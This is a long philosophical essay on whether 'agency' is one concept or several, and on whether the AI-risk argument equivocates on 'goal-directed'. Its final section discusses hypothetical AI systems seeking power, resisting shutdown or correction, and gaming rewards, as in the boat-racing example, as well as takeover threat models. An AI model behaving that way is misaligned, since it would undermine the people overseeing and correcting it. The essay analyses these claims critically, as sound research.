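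Abel and colleagues don't define a frame formally and leave the choice of frame open, but they mention one possible rule: prefer frames that predict or explain more. This rule would give them a single concept of agency, but that concept would be the intentional-stance notion or something very close to it, and anyone who rejected that notion would reject the rule.

Some theorists object to letting an observer draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from Barandiaran and others, who in 2009 required an agent to set itself apart from its surroundings. Longin (2020) explains the reasoning in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. If an individual needs an observer to mark it off, then the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument. I don't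 find it convincing as an objection to frames, because the regress starts only if nothing is an individual until somebody marks it off. Frame-dependence doesn't require that, so an observer can draw a boundary without first being marked off by another observer.

People can also apply the 2009 definition's conditions and reach very different conclusions. Longin applies them to AI systems and finds that all the systems qualify as agents, partly because he accepts goals that programmers supply, such as reducing errors. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that current language models are agents. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), their version of the conditions requires an agent's norms to come from what it needs to continue existing. Stating the frame would at least have made this disagreement visible.

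### Scores instead of verdicts

We could also keep a single concept of agency and treat it as a matter of degree. Longin proposes a scale that runs from a broad notion, which even a cell satisfies, to a narrow one that requires beliefs, desires and intentions. On his account, every AI system satisfies the broad notion and none satisfies the narrow one, so neither distinguishes a humanoid robot from diagnostic software. But systems fit on one scale only if their abilities increase together, and often they don't.

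Other writers therefore give each system a profile, a set of scores on several dimensions. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without outside prompting, and learning from experience), efficacy (affecting the world without a human go-between), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that the system can reflect on). Dung thinks no single dimension is enough because agency has to explain too many different things.

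His first dimension, goal-directedness, resolves part of the dispute between notions of agency by treating them as different levels on one scale. A system is minimally goal-directed if we can predict, understand or control it better by crediting it with goals, so bacteria qualify and pocket calculators don't. It is highly goal-directed if it represents how valuable different outcomes are and calculates which action is likely to do best. A lookup table that copies an agent would meet only the lower standard, and that would leave no further disagreement about whether it is an agent.

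The dispute comes back when we try to measure the higher standard. Dung allows us to examine a system's algorithm or test its behaviour. In a common behavioural test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unattractive. A rat that acts from habit keeps pressing, while a rat that considers the outcome stops. A complete lookup table copied from the second rat would also pass this test, but examining its algorithm would reveal no calculation.

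Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They keep autonomy and efficacy and add goal complexity (how far a system can break a goal down and balance the parts) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). A system with no goal, or no way to influence its environment, is not an agent. They scored four systems, the newest of which was a 2024 language model:

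| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two frameworks both use the word "efficacy" but define it differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 more efficacy than AlphaGo, because a chatbot influences the real world through the people who read its answers. Dung doesn't count effects that depend on a human go-between. He says that language models without tools lack even minimal efficacy and that an AI playing a video game has a little, which reverses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ranking.

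A list of dimensions also needs a reason for grouping them, or "agency" will be a label for whatever the list's author chose to measure. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, suggest one in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper they updated in July 2026. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They claim that these form a connected "functional kind", meaning that together they enable a system to do a job such as pursuing a goal over time as circumstances change.

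A system that has goals and can represent its options can estimate how well each option would serve those goals, and use the estimates to choose. When the result differs from its estimates, it can correct them and choose better next time. It is autonomous to the extent that it does all this without outside control. These connections give a monist more than Ngo's loose cluster, because they explain why the traits belong on one list. The stronger claim that agency is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever our purposes are, is a separate dispute.

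But a system can count as an agent without all seven capacities. Chai and Railton accept a sponge larva, which can't plan but swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. They also accept a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust. They exclude a grain of sand in a current, even if it moves in the same way as the larva. They don't say how many capacities a system can lose before it stops being an agent. The argument from connections gets weaker with each loss, because a larva that never revises its expectations, for example, lacks part of the loop that was supposed to unify the list.

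### Reasoning with profiles

People mostly want to know whether something is an agent so they can draw conclusions from the answer. A profile can replace a yes-or-no answer only if it supports such conclusions.

A system's score on a single dimension is sometimes more useful than a verdict on whether it is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the strength of human oversight should match how independent a system is. This is more useful than a rule that all agents need oversight, but we can apply it using the autonomy score alone, so we no longer need a concept of agency.

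Claims that one system is more of an agent than another are harder to handle. Dung counts such a claim as true, taken literally, if the first system scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Among the four systems above, this rule ranks Claude above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It leaves the other three pairs unranked. For example, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

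We could force a ranking by adding up the scores, which gives the car 14 and Claude 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. The framework doesn't specify which weights to use, and the levels are only ranks, so a step from 3 to 4 on one dimension need not equal a step from 2 to 3 on another.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) also arrives at a partial order for living systems, which leaves some pairs unranked. The paper uses "agency" to name only one of four conditions, alongside autonomy, goal-directedness and open-endedness.

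Researchers can avoid unranked pairs by varying one dimension at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition and varies only autonomy between scenarios, so greater agency in its experiments always means greater autonomy. This is legitimate, and the paper states it openly, but a reader who saw only a headline about "agency" could easily apply the findings to a system that differed in generality instead.

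Even when one system outranks another in agency, we can conclude that it is more dangerous only if danger rises, or at least doesn't fall, along every dimension. Dung thinks four of his dimensions are relevant to existential risk from AI but is unsure about intentionality. A system that can reflect on its goals and revise them might be harder to control, or it might be less inclined to seek power. If the second is right, a system could be safer than another because it has more agency.

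Many arguments need a threshold because their conclusions concern all systems of a certain kind. We can set one by choosing a region of the space of profiles, such as every system above some level of planning, autonomy and efficacy, and an argument about the systems in that region can be valid. But the region is itself a yes-or-no concept, and different arguments need different regions. For moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake, Dung considers goal-directedness, planning and intentionality, but not efficacy. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on everything else. They would fall within a region drawn for moral status but not one drawn for the power to act in the world unaided.

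Fourie points out that we can't tell from such profiles what type of agency a system has, such as moral or legal agency. For example, scores for planning or autonomy don't explain why a company can sign a contract but a young child generally can't.

A monist can reply that the regions all lie in one space. If one argument is about systems that plan well and another is about systems that act without supervision, we can see where the two groups overlap and look for systems that belong to only one. This comparison is much harder with four separately defined notions. But it requires people to score systems on the same dimensions, and they currently can't agree whether a chatbot has more efficacy than a program that plays games.

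## What is the case for several concepts of agency?

Pluralists about agency start from the purposes for which people use the concept, and argue that no single concept serves them all.

Suppose a chain of petrol stations trained a neural network by trial and error to set profitable prices, then stopped training it and kept it unchanged. The owner of a rival station wants to predict tomorrow's price. A competition regulator wants to know whether the program has an incentive to push up other stations' prices. An engineer wants to stop the program from raising prices during floods, and a court has to decide who should compensate the drivers who paid too much in the last flood.

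The intentional-stance notion suits the rival owner best. The short description "it wants profit" lets her predict a price rise when the station across the road closes. The behavioural notion also helps if she plans to undercut the chain, since she will want to know whether the program usually wins back the customers it loses. The mechanistic notion is little use to her because she can't see inside the network. The causal-incentive notion would mislead her because it generally excludes frozen policies, and if she therefore stopped thinking of the program as seeking profit, her predictions would get worse.

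The regulator needs the causal-incentive notion. She could ask the chain to retrain the network in a simulated market where its prices have no effect on what other stations charge. If the new network charges less, the chance to influence other stations probably helped shape the old one's prices. She can't learn this from how well the goal of profit predicts the prices, because a network that ignores its rivals and one that pushes their prices up may be equally easy to predict.

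The engineer needs to know how the program sets its prices. If it compares possible prices using an internal estimate of profit, she may be able to add a penalty for flood-time increases in one place. If it works like a lookup table, she will have to rewrite every entry that mentions a flood. Both kinds of program could charge identical prices, so she can't tell which repair she needs by watching the prices. She might learn from retraining experiments why the program came to raise prices in floods, but not which part of the network to edit.

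None of the four notions is enough for the court to assign blame. A thermostat steers, and AlphaGo's policy network is easy to predict from a goal, but nobody blames either. The court needs to know who could have understood that the flood prices were wrong and acted on that understanding. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention comes closer, because we usually blame people more for harm they intended. But a dog can intend to get a sausage, and a driver who kills someone while reading a text message is to blame without having intended it. The court needs a further concept, usually called moral agency, and will probably look for moral agents among the people who run the chain.

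A monist can reply that all these people are testing for one property in different ways, as doctors use different tests for measles. But doctors who disagree can look for the virus, while the rival owner and the regulator seem to have nothing further to look for once they know how the pricing program behaves, how it would have turned out under different training, and how it computes its prices. Even then, the owner has a reason to call the program an agent, and the regulator has a reason to call only its training an agent.

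### Organisms as agents

Philosophers of biology face a similar choice. Samir Okasha distinguishes two motives for calling organisms agents. One is to distinguish organisms from other biological entities, such as their organs or species. The other is to explain evolved behaviour. A biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This description can help the biologist see why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even if the rat has no such thoughts.

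Okasha also separates four concepts of an agent:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is doing something, but a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not. Hearts and cells are minimal agents. A species isn't, because extinction is only something that happens to it when its members die.
- An intelligent agent, in the sense of the AI textbooks, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. Nearly all organisms qualify, and so do thermostats.
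- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently enough that we can describe it as maximising something.
- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen is not one.

Okasha recommends the intentional or the rational concept for explaining evolved behaviour. The story about the rat treats her as an intentional agent. The biologist Alan Grafen uses something close to the economist's concept when he describes organisms as if they were maximising a measure of fitness. The intelligent-agent concept comes closest to capturing what is special about organisms, but it also covers the immune system, which senses and responds too. Okasha thinks the missing element is autonomy, which none of the four concepts captures. The existing concepts are therefore not enough for this purpose, as they are not for the court's.

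Some biologists doubt that the purpose is worth serving. *Biological agency* examines the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and finds it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. If that is right, strong versions of the first motive fail. The story about the rat is unaffected, because a biologist who tells it already relies on natural selection for the explanation. Pluralists who defend a concept by naming a purpose for it therefore also have to show that the concept helps.

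### Does careful revision lead to one answer?

A monist could grant that people begin with different purposes and still expect reflective equilibrium to lead them to agree. Critics have long objected that people who start from different judgements will end up with different but equally coherent views. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested this objection with computer simulations.

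The simulations use a formal model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021. A simulated inquirer has a set of judgements, C, and a theory, T, which are both sets of sentences. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The inquirer wants the theory to fit the judgements (A), to imply a lot from a few principles (S), and not to stray too far from the judgements it started with (F). Freivogel mostly weighted these aims as follows:

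Z = 0.55 A + 0.35 S + 0.10 F

The inquirer picks the theory that gives the highest Z for its current judgements, then the judgements that give the highest Z for that theory, and repeats both steps until it meets a stopping rule. It has reached full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and judgements has a higher Z and the theory implies exactly the judgements the inquirer holds.

In Freivogel's example, an inquirer starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With the weights above, the inquirer adopts the principle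 and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. With other weights, the inquirer might have kept the second judgement and looked for another principle.

For the main experiment, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven meaningless sentences and gave each set two random starting points. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of these led to exactly one. The same starting point therefore usually leads to the same equilibrium, but not always, because the model breaks ties at random. Different starting points lead to the same equilibrium much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to a single equilibrium, only 648, about 27 per cent, led to the same one.

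Freivogel then looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of judgements are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Part of this increase has little to do with convergence, because many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves and so were incompatible with every other set, whereas every full equilibrium is consistent. The average similarity of the paired judgements also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is better evidence of convergence but a modest change.

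To test the charge that anything goes, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only to 22 different ones. Those 22 still conflicted a great deal. In all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another.

Simple, powerful theories were the main source of agreement. When Freivogel raised the weight on S to 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18 per cent at the start to 57 per cent at the end. With that weight at 0.10 and much more weight on the starting judgements, the share rose only from 13 to 23 per cent. This suggests that researchers who care most about finding general laws of agency are more likely to agree than those who care most about keeping their starting judgements about thermostats.

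Freivogel concludes that several incompatible views can each be justified, but far from all views can be. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) are more pessimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They built a different model in which every member of a community is sure to reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a few equilibria.

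We should be careful about applying either result to agency. Freivogel's starting points were random, but nearly everyone who studies agency begins by agreeing that people are agents and stones are not. In his simulations, similar starting points led to similar results. His inquirers also never talk to one another, while real ones might revise their views on learning that others had reached different conclusions. On the other hand, his paired inquirers had the same background arguments and weights, and the engineer and the rival station owner probably share neither.

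The simulations also concern people who each end with one view, whereas pluralists about agency claim that a single person should keep several concepts. So the simulations show at most that the method doesn't guarantee a single result. But Freivogel's proposal that people report an equilibrium together with the starting judgements, background and weights that led to it suits a pluralist. Once the engineer and the station owner do this, each can accept the other's definition for the other's purpose.

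### When to split a concept and when to drop the word

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, say that a concept has fragmented when a term widely thought to have one meaning turns out to have several, none privileged, and people adopt different definitions for different theoretical uses. One of their examples is species, which some biologists define by common descent and others by interbreeding. The interbreeding definition doesn't fit organisms that reproduce asexually, but biologists who gave it up would neglect interbreeding's role in the evolution of many other organisms.

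Taylor and Vickers think that concepts often fragment in the same way. Researchers propose definitions and find counterexamples to all of them. They then start judging definitions by usefulness rather than by whether they fit every case, and discover that more than one is useful. A monist, who wants to keep a single concept, has to say where this process fails. The process seems to be well advanced for agency. Researchers have offered the bottle cap, the rock in the pipe and the paralysed person as counterexamples, and Shimi came to ask what each use of goal-directedness requires. A monist would probably do best to deny that the uses require different definitions.

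They also list twenty concepts, from acid to memory, that have fragmented or plausibly might, and infer that many more will. This is weaker support for pluralism, because a list of fragmented concepts can't show how often scientists settle on a single replacement, as they did with temperature.

*Splitting Concepts* (2022) applies a stricter test to the concept of a concept. It argues that psychologists should split this concept because explaining different phenomena requires different kinds of mental representation, which the mind processes independently. Under the same test, the mechanistic notion of agency would probably count as a separate concept, since a planner and a lookup table that make the same moves need different explanations. The behavioural and intentional-stance notions might not count as two concepts, because they rest on much the same facts. Taylor and Vickers don't require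 separate kinds of thing in nature, so they would keep both notions if researchers found both useful.

After splitting a concept, we have to decide what to do with the old word. Taylor and Vickers recommend dropping it in some discussions and keeping it in others. The case for dropping it gets stronger as the word takes on more theoretical roles and as an argument depends more on it. For example, materials scientists mean several things by "hard", including resistance to scratching, denting and breaking. They can keep using the word in conversation, but they should say which property they mean when the differences matter.

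By these standards, a programmer can harmlessly write "the agent deleted the file" in a bug report, because no conclusion depends on the word "agent". Someone who argues that a frozen policy is an agent and will therefore resist changes to its goals should restate the argument without the word. Replacing it with "goal-directed" wouldn't help, because goal-directedness means something different under each notion of agency. It would be better to say that the policy does well across certain conditions, or that it would have been different if it had been trained differently.

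Instead of dropping the word "agent", researchers could define it. Taylor and Vickers think defining a word often fails, and they give an example from the philosophy of physics. Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, and explained what he meant by a "theory". Critics who understood the theory slightly differently still told him he was wrong, although they agreed with him about nearly all of the physics. However, Taylor and Vickers also say that we lose only time and some misleading questions when we drop a word. This underestimates the loss, because a researcher who never uses the word "agent" will find it harder to notice that a result about bacteria bears on a question about robots.

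### How the concepts would relate

If we keep several concepts of agency, we need to know how they relate to each other. Belleri's *On Pluralism and Conceptual Engineering* distinguishes three possibilities. In tolerant pluralism, the concepts are compatible, perhaps because each describes one aspect of the same thing. In intolerant pluralism, they compete, and only one is right about the thing in question. In indifferent pluralism, each describes a separate part of reality.

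Her examples include proposals to split the concepts of gender and knowledge. Ingo Brigandt and Esther Rosario suggest one concept of gender for explaining discrimination, another for assigning legal rights and social recognition, and a third for empowering people through their gender identity. Jennifer Nado suggests that how much evidence a person needs in order to know something should depend on what she is doing. When she is deciding how to act, it should depend on her own situation, and when she is telling other people something, it should depend on theirs. Belleri asks why the gender concepts all count as concepts of gender. If they have something in common, we should be able to say what it is, and if they don't, it is puzzling that one word ever seemed right for them all.

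For agency, intolerant pluralism is close to monism, because on that view only one concept is correct in the end. Indifferent pluralism separates the concepts too sharply. If behaving like an agent and containing an agent's machinery had nothing to do with each other, it would be a coincidence that human beings do both, and a network's planning-like behaviour would have given Bush and colleagues no reason to look for plans inside it. Tolerant pluralism fits better, though verdicts such as the behavioural and mechanistic ones on the lookup table are compatible only because they attribute different properties to it.

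Building on Wittgenstein, *Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) offers a looser kind of unity, in which a word is associated with a family of concepts. Each member of the family is a whole concept with its own definition, unlike the traits in Ngo's cluster, which belong to one concept. The family has a paradigm, and new concepts may join if the paradigm shifts over time. For agency, the paradigm is presumably an adult human being. If people came to think first of software when they heard the word "agent", the family might come to include a concept that fits a program running as a thousand copies at once, even if it fits a human being rather badly.

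This approach also helps with Strawson's complaint that people who replace a concept change the subject. According to the paper, topics can be broad or narrow. The regulator and the engineer share the broad topic of agency but are discussing different narrow ones. Belleri thinks changing the subject is acceptable if people can explain how the new concept relates to the old one. Brun goes further and argues that reflective equilibrium can explain how people defend rival accounts of a contested concept without talking past each other. So a pluralist doesn't have to treat every dispute about agency as a confusion over words. For example, two engineers who both want to know what to edit inside a network can really disagree about which mechanistic definition is better.

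### Arguments from the nature of agency

Some philosophers need agency to have a single nature because they want to derive norms from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes arguments that start from what makes something an action and draw conclusions about what form reasons for acting must take. Constitutivists use this strategy in ethics. They argue that anyone who wonders how to live is already an agent, and that being an agent commits one to some principle or aim, so nobody who asks the question can escape that commitment. Christine Korsgaard thinks the commitment includes Kant's demand that we act only on principles we could will as universal laws, while David Velleman thinks it is the aim of understanding oneself.

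Elijah Millgram's pluralism about action threatens all such arguments. He thinks that *action* and *agent* are like *game*, which Wittgenstein said has no feature common to all its cases. Even if we couldn't avoid playing games, we wouldn't have to compete, because some games, such as catch, aren't competitive. Similarly, even if we can't avoid being agents, it doesn't follow that we have to aim at self-understanding, because there may be ways of being an agent that don't involve it. A constitutivist who overlooks this shifts from a broad sense of *agent* that we can't avoid satisfying to a narrower one that we can.

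Millgram also compares theories of action with styles of computer programming, since both describe ways to control a process. Programmers had to invent the modular style, in which separate functions do separate jobs, and it would be crazy for them to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. He thinks it is just as unpromising to ask which control structures are essential to action, and that we should instead ask which ones we can design and what benefits they would bring.

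Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, replies that neither argument is decisive. Philosophers' failure to find the nature of agency may mean that it has none, or only that they haven't found it yet. It is also hard to argue that agency must lack a nature, because the argument has to start with a description of agency, which then looks like an account of its nature. For example, Millgram describes human beings as "serial hyperspecializers", who can train as a comics inker and later as a professor of French. If this ability to retrain ourselves is what makes our agency special, it is part of the nature of our agency.

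Walden suggests that agency is an essentially contested kind, like art. Artists keep changing what counts as art, but they can't make just anything count, because they depend on an audience to recognise what they do. People who invent new ways to live depend on others in the same way. So agency has a nature, but nobody can settle it for good, and constitutivists can't derive a particular principle from it. Walden thinks they may still be able to show that every agent has to take part in the debate over what agency is, and therefore has to recognise other people, which could support a morality based on mutual recognition.

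He presents this last step as a sketch, and it has a gap, because someone who pretends to be a surgeon depends completely on other people's recognition but doesn't respect them. The reply also applies only to human agency, since bacteria don't debate how to live. It gives constitutivists a way to continue their project for beings like us, but it doesn't show that biologists and ethicists are studying one kind of thing.

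Zardai (2016) argues for pluralism about action on the grounds that "action" can mean either the doing or the thing done, and that some doings are events, some are processes and some are causings. If he is right, "What are actions?" has no single correct answer, whatever our reason for asking.

### Is agency a natural kind?

In a related online dispute among AI safety researchers, one of them denied that agency is a natural kind, independent of our interests. She compared agency to personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it. He held that there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person over time, beyond facts about how their mental states are connected. She argued that when we ask about a system's agency, we likewise really want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. On this view, "agent" usefully summarizes such facts about humans but may mislead us about AI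 systems.

She was mainly worried about a view of what agents ought to become. People who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that a real agent maximises utility, and that people and animals fall short of this ideal. The usual argument for the ideal is that others can exploit anyone whose preferences don't fit it. Suppose someone prefers a well-paid writing job to a badly paid one, but doesn't prefer either to a job in law, or the law job to either. A schemer could persuade this person to swap the well-paid writing job for the law job, and then the law job for the badly paid writing job. But this person can avoid the trap without ranking law against writing, by refusing any swap that isn't a definite improvement.

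One critic objected that she hadn't said what standard a natural kind has to meet. If a concept qualifies by being useful in our best science, as W. V. Quine's approach suggests, agency seems to qualify as much as many other concepts in biology do. A stricter standard might exclude those concepts too. She answered that she wanted a clear boundary or a clear property that comes in degrees, but admitted that *natural kind* is probably not a natural kind itself. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that moves, senses and manipulates things.

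The same critic said that she had conflated agency with rationality. The example of the two careers concerns what consistent preferences require, and we can reject utility maximisation as an ideal while still using a concept of agency that doesn't involve it. She agreed that these were claims about rationality, but thought that people often tacitly assume agents will try to become rational. That assumption deserves criticism, but we can criticise it whether or not agency is a natural kind.

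The dispute matters less to pluralism than it might seem. Chemists needed two concepts because *jade* turned out to cover two natural kinds. But gardeners manage well with one concept of a weed, even though whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, and so *weed* doesn't correspond to any natural kind.

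## Do arguments about AI risk change the meaning of "agent" between premises?

The best-known argument that advanced AI endangers humanity depends on the term "goal-directed." If the term changes meaning between premises, the argument contains an equivocation and its conclusion doesn't follow.

### The argument in numbered premises

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument in three parts before criticising it. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe by human standards, and they will be able to take control of the future from people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organise their version around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would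 build such systems. Power-seeking is the first step in their version, while Grace mentions it among the reasons for expecting most goals to be bad. We can combine the two versions as follows:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. Goal-directed systems seek power and try to preserve themselves, because both are useful means to almost any goal.
3. The goals of superhuman AI systems will probably differ from the goals people meant them to have.
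4. Superhuman AI systems that seek power will probably be able to gain it at people's expense.
5. So superhuman AI systems will probably endanger people.

Grace lists three reasons for premise 1: goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable, training may produce them even if nobody intends it, and "coherence arguments" may imply that slightly goal-directed systems will become more so.

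Premise 2 rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals help with a wide variety of final goals. For example, Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

Training can go wrong in at least two ways that support premise 3. Designers may reward the wrong thing, as when a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. One system learned to gather apples and avoid monsters, and collected shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places without monsters, where they were useless.

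Premise 4 is about ability. Superhuman systems might gain power by outwitting people or, since software is easy to copy, by cooperating in huge numbers. People might also hand over control because the systems are useful.

### Replacing the word with subscripts

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a way to check whether an argument depends on a word. He begins with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man passes to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but he never gets behind it. Once people say which of these they mean by "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

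Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and asking whether people can still state a disagreement. If they disagree about what something is, we can give each account its own subscripted term. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their disagreement is real. If they agree about everything we can say with the new terms, they were probably disagreeing only about the word.

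Chalmers designed this test for disputes between people, but he also mentions people who seem to agree on a sentence because they understand a word in it differently. Similarly, one reader can accept every premise of the risk argument while understanding "goal-directed" differently in each. We can therefore apply his subscripts to the argument itself. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, says that for theoretical purposes we can express with a new word whatever we could express by giving an old word a new meaning. If so, a sound risk argument should remain sound when we replace "goal-directed" with a separate subscripted term for each meaning.

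Let goal-directed_B, goal-directed_I, goal-directed_C and goal-directed_M stand for the behavioural, intentional-stance, causal-incentive and mechanistic notions.

If we use goal-directed_B throughout, premise 1 is fairly easy to believe, since people will pay for systems that reliably produce results. But premise 2 is false as it stands, because a thermostat steers towards a temperature without seeking power. We could restrict premise 2 to highly capable systems, but then we would have to explain why a more capable system would seek power.

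Goal-directed_I leaves open which situations the predictions have to succeed in. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a table. They make identical moves, so we can predict both by supposing that they want to win. If we reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly and the second plays terribly.

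Premise 2 is a prediction about unfamiliar situations, such as someone trying to switch the system off. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* likewise treats risk arguments as predictions of how a system will behave in deployment, given how it behaved in training. If a goal predicts a system's behaviour only in familiar situations, we have little reason to expect the system to resist being switched off. If we require the goal to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations too, premise 2 becomes much more plausible, but we need much more evidence for premise 1.

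A frozen policy is generally not goal-directed_C, although the training process that produced it is. If premise 1 is about training, it is very plausible. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that training produces power-seeking policies wherever power helps to earn reward. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover cases where power never helped during training. A language-model agent may itself be goal-directed_C if it adapts to what it reads. Premise 2 is then a claim about what the agent will do when it learns that power would help with its task.

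Premise 2 is most plausible for goal-directed_M. A system that represents an outcome and compares plans for reaching it could discover that money would help, even if nobody had trained it to acquire money. But the system also has to search a wide range of plans and understand what power could do for it. The program that computes √2 meets Hubinger and colleagues' version of the mechanistic notion, but it will never consider acquiring money.

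"Goal-directed" isn't the only term in premise 2 that needs care. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* breaks the argument for the premise into steps: an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin argues that the second step fails on both accounts of "promotes" he considers. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent has a reason to seek resources, and a system that never compares plans might not act on that reason.

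The table shows which notion of agency makes each step most plausible. It lists the three reasons for premise 1 separately because they favour different notions. The entries come from applying the definitions. A step may be doubtful even under the notion that makes it most plausible.

| Step | Most favourable notion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People will want to buy goal-directed AI (premise 1) | Behavioural | Buyers pay for results, whatever machinery produces them |
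| Training will produce goal-directed AI (premise 1) | Causal-incentive, if we count the training process | Training would have produced another policy if actions had had different effects |
| Coherence will make AI more goal-directed (premise 1) | Mechanistic | The pressure acts on conflicting preferences inside a system |
| Goal-directed AI will seek power (premise 2) | Mechanistic, with a wide search | The system can discover for itself that power is useful |
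| AI will have the wrong goals (premise 3) | Intentional-stance | Many goals predict the same behaviour in training, and most are not the intended one |
| AI will be able to gain power (premise 4) | None in particular | This depends on ability |

If we read "goal-directed" in each premise in the sense that makes that premise most plausible, the argument is invalid. We can't infer whether superhuman AI will seek power from "superhuman AI will be goal-directed_B" and "systems that are goal-directed_M and search widely seek power". Premise 3 has a similar problem. We can truthfully say that the boat-racing system "wanted" points, but this doesn't show that it would have resisted a designer who tried to correct it.

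### Grace's objection and a reply

Grace made much the same objection in her 2022 essay. She argued that economic pressure, training and coherence may each favour some kind of goal-directedness, but perhaps not the kind that makes a system want to control everything.

She thinks that premise 2 would hold for utility maximisers. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves a particular utility function, given its beliefs, so it has a reason to control anything that would help. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could in principle agree on red cubes. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for it.

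Utility maximisation is a demanding standard for how consistently, and in how many ways, a system pursues a goal. It isn't quite the same as any of the four notions, since a complete lookup table copied from a utility maximiser would behave like one without comparing any plans. So a system can fall short of what premise 2 requires because it has the wrong internal mechanisms, or because it has roughly the right ones but uses them only on a narrow task.

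Grace calls systems that push towards goals without maximising utility "pseudo-agents". Every real system is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation would take too much computation, but some come closer to perfect maximisation than others. Her range has a thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

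Near the thermostat end of the spectrum, she imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as "if in the hallway, then move north". Together these rules might keep a house tidy very reliably. But the robot wouldn't look for new ways to do this, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

Economic pressure may favour something between these extremes. Customers want a system that can work out for itself how to achieve an objective, but they also have a reason to avoid utility maximisers if these tend to do serious damage when their goals are slightly wrong. Grace compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that customers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because other people will suffer some of the side effects.

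Bales and colleagues report a similar disagreement. Joe Carlsmith argues that systems with goals will be well suited to complex tasks, so people may build them deliberately or training may produce them by accident. Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI that doesn't have goals in the relevant sense.

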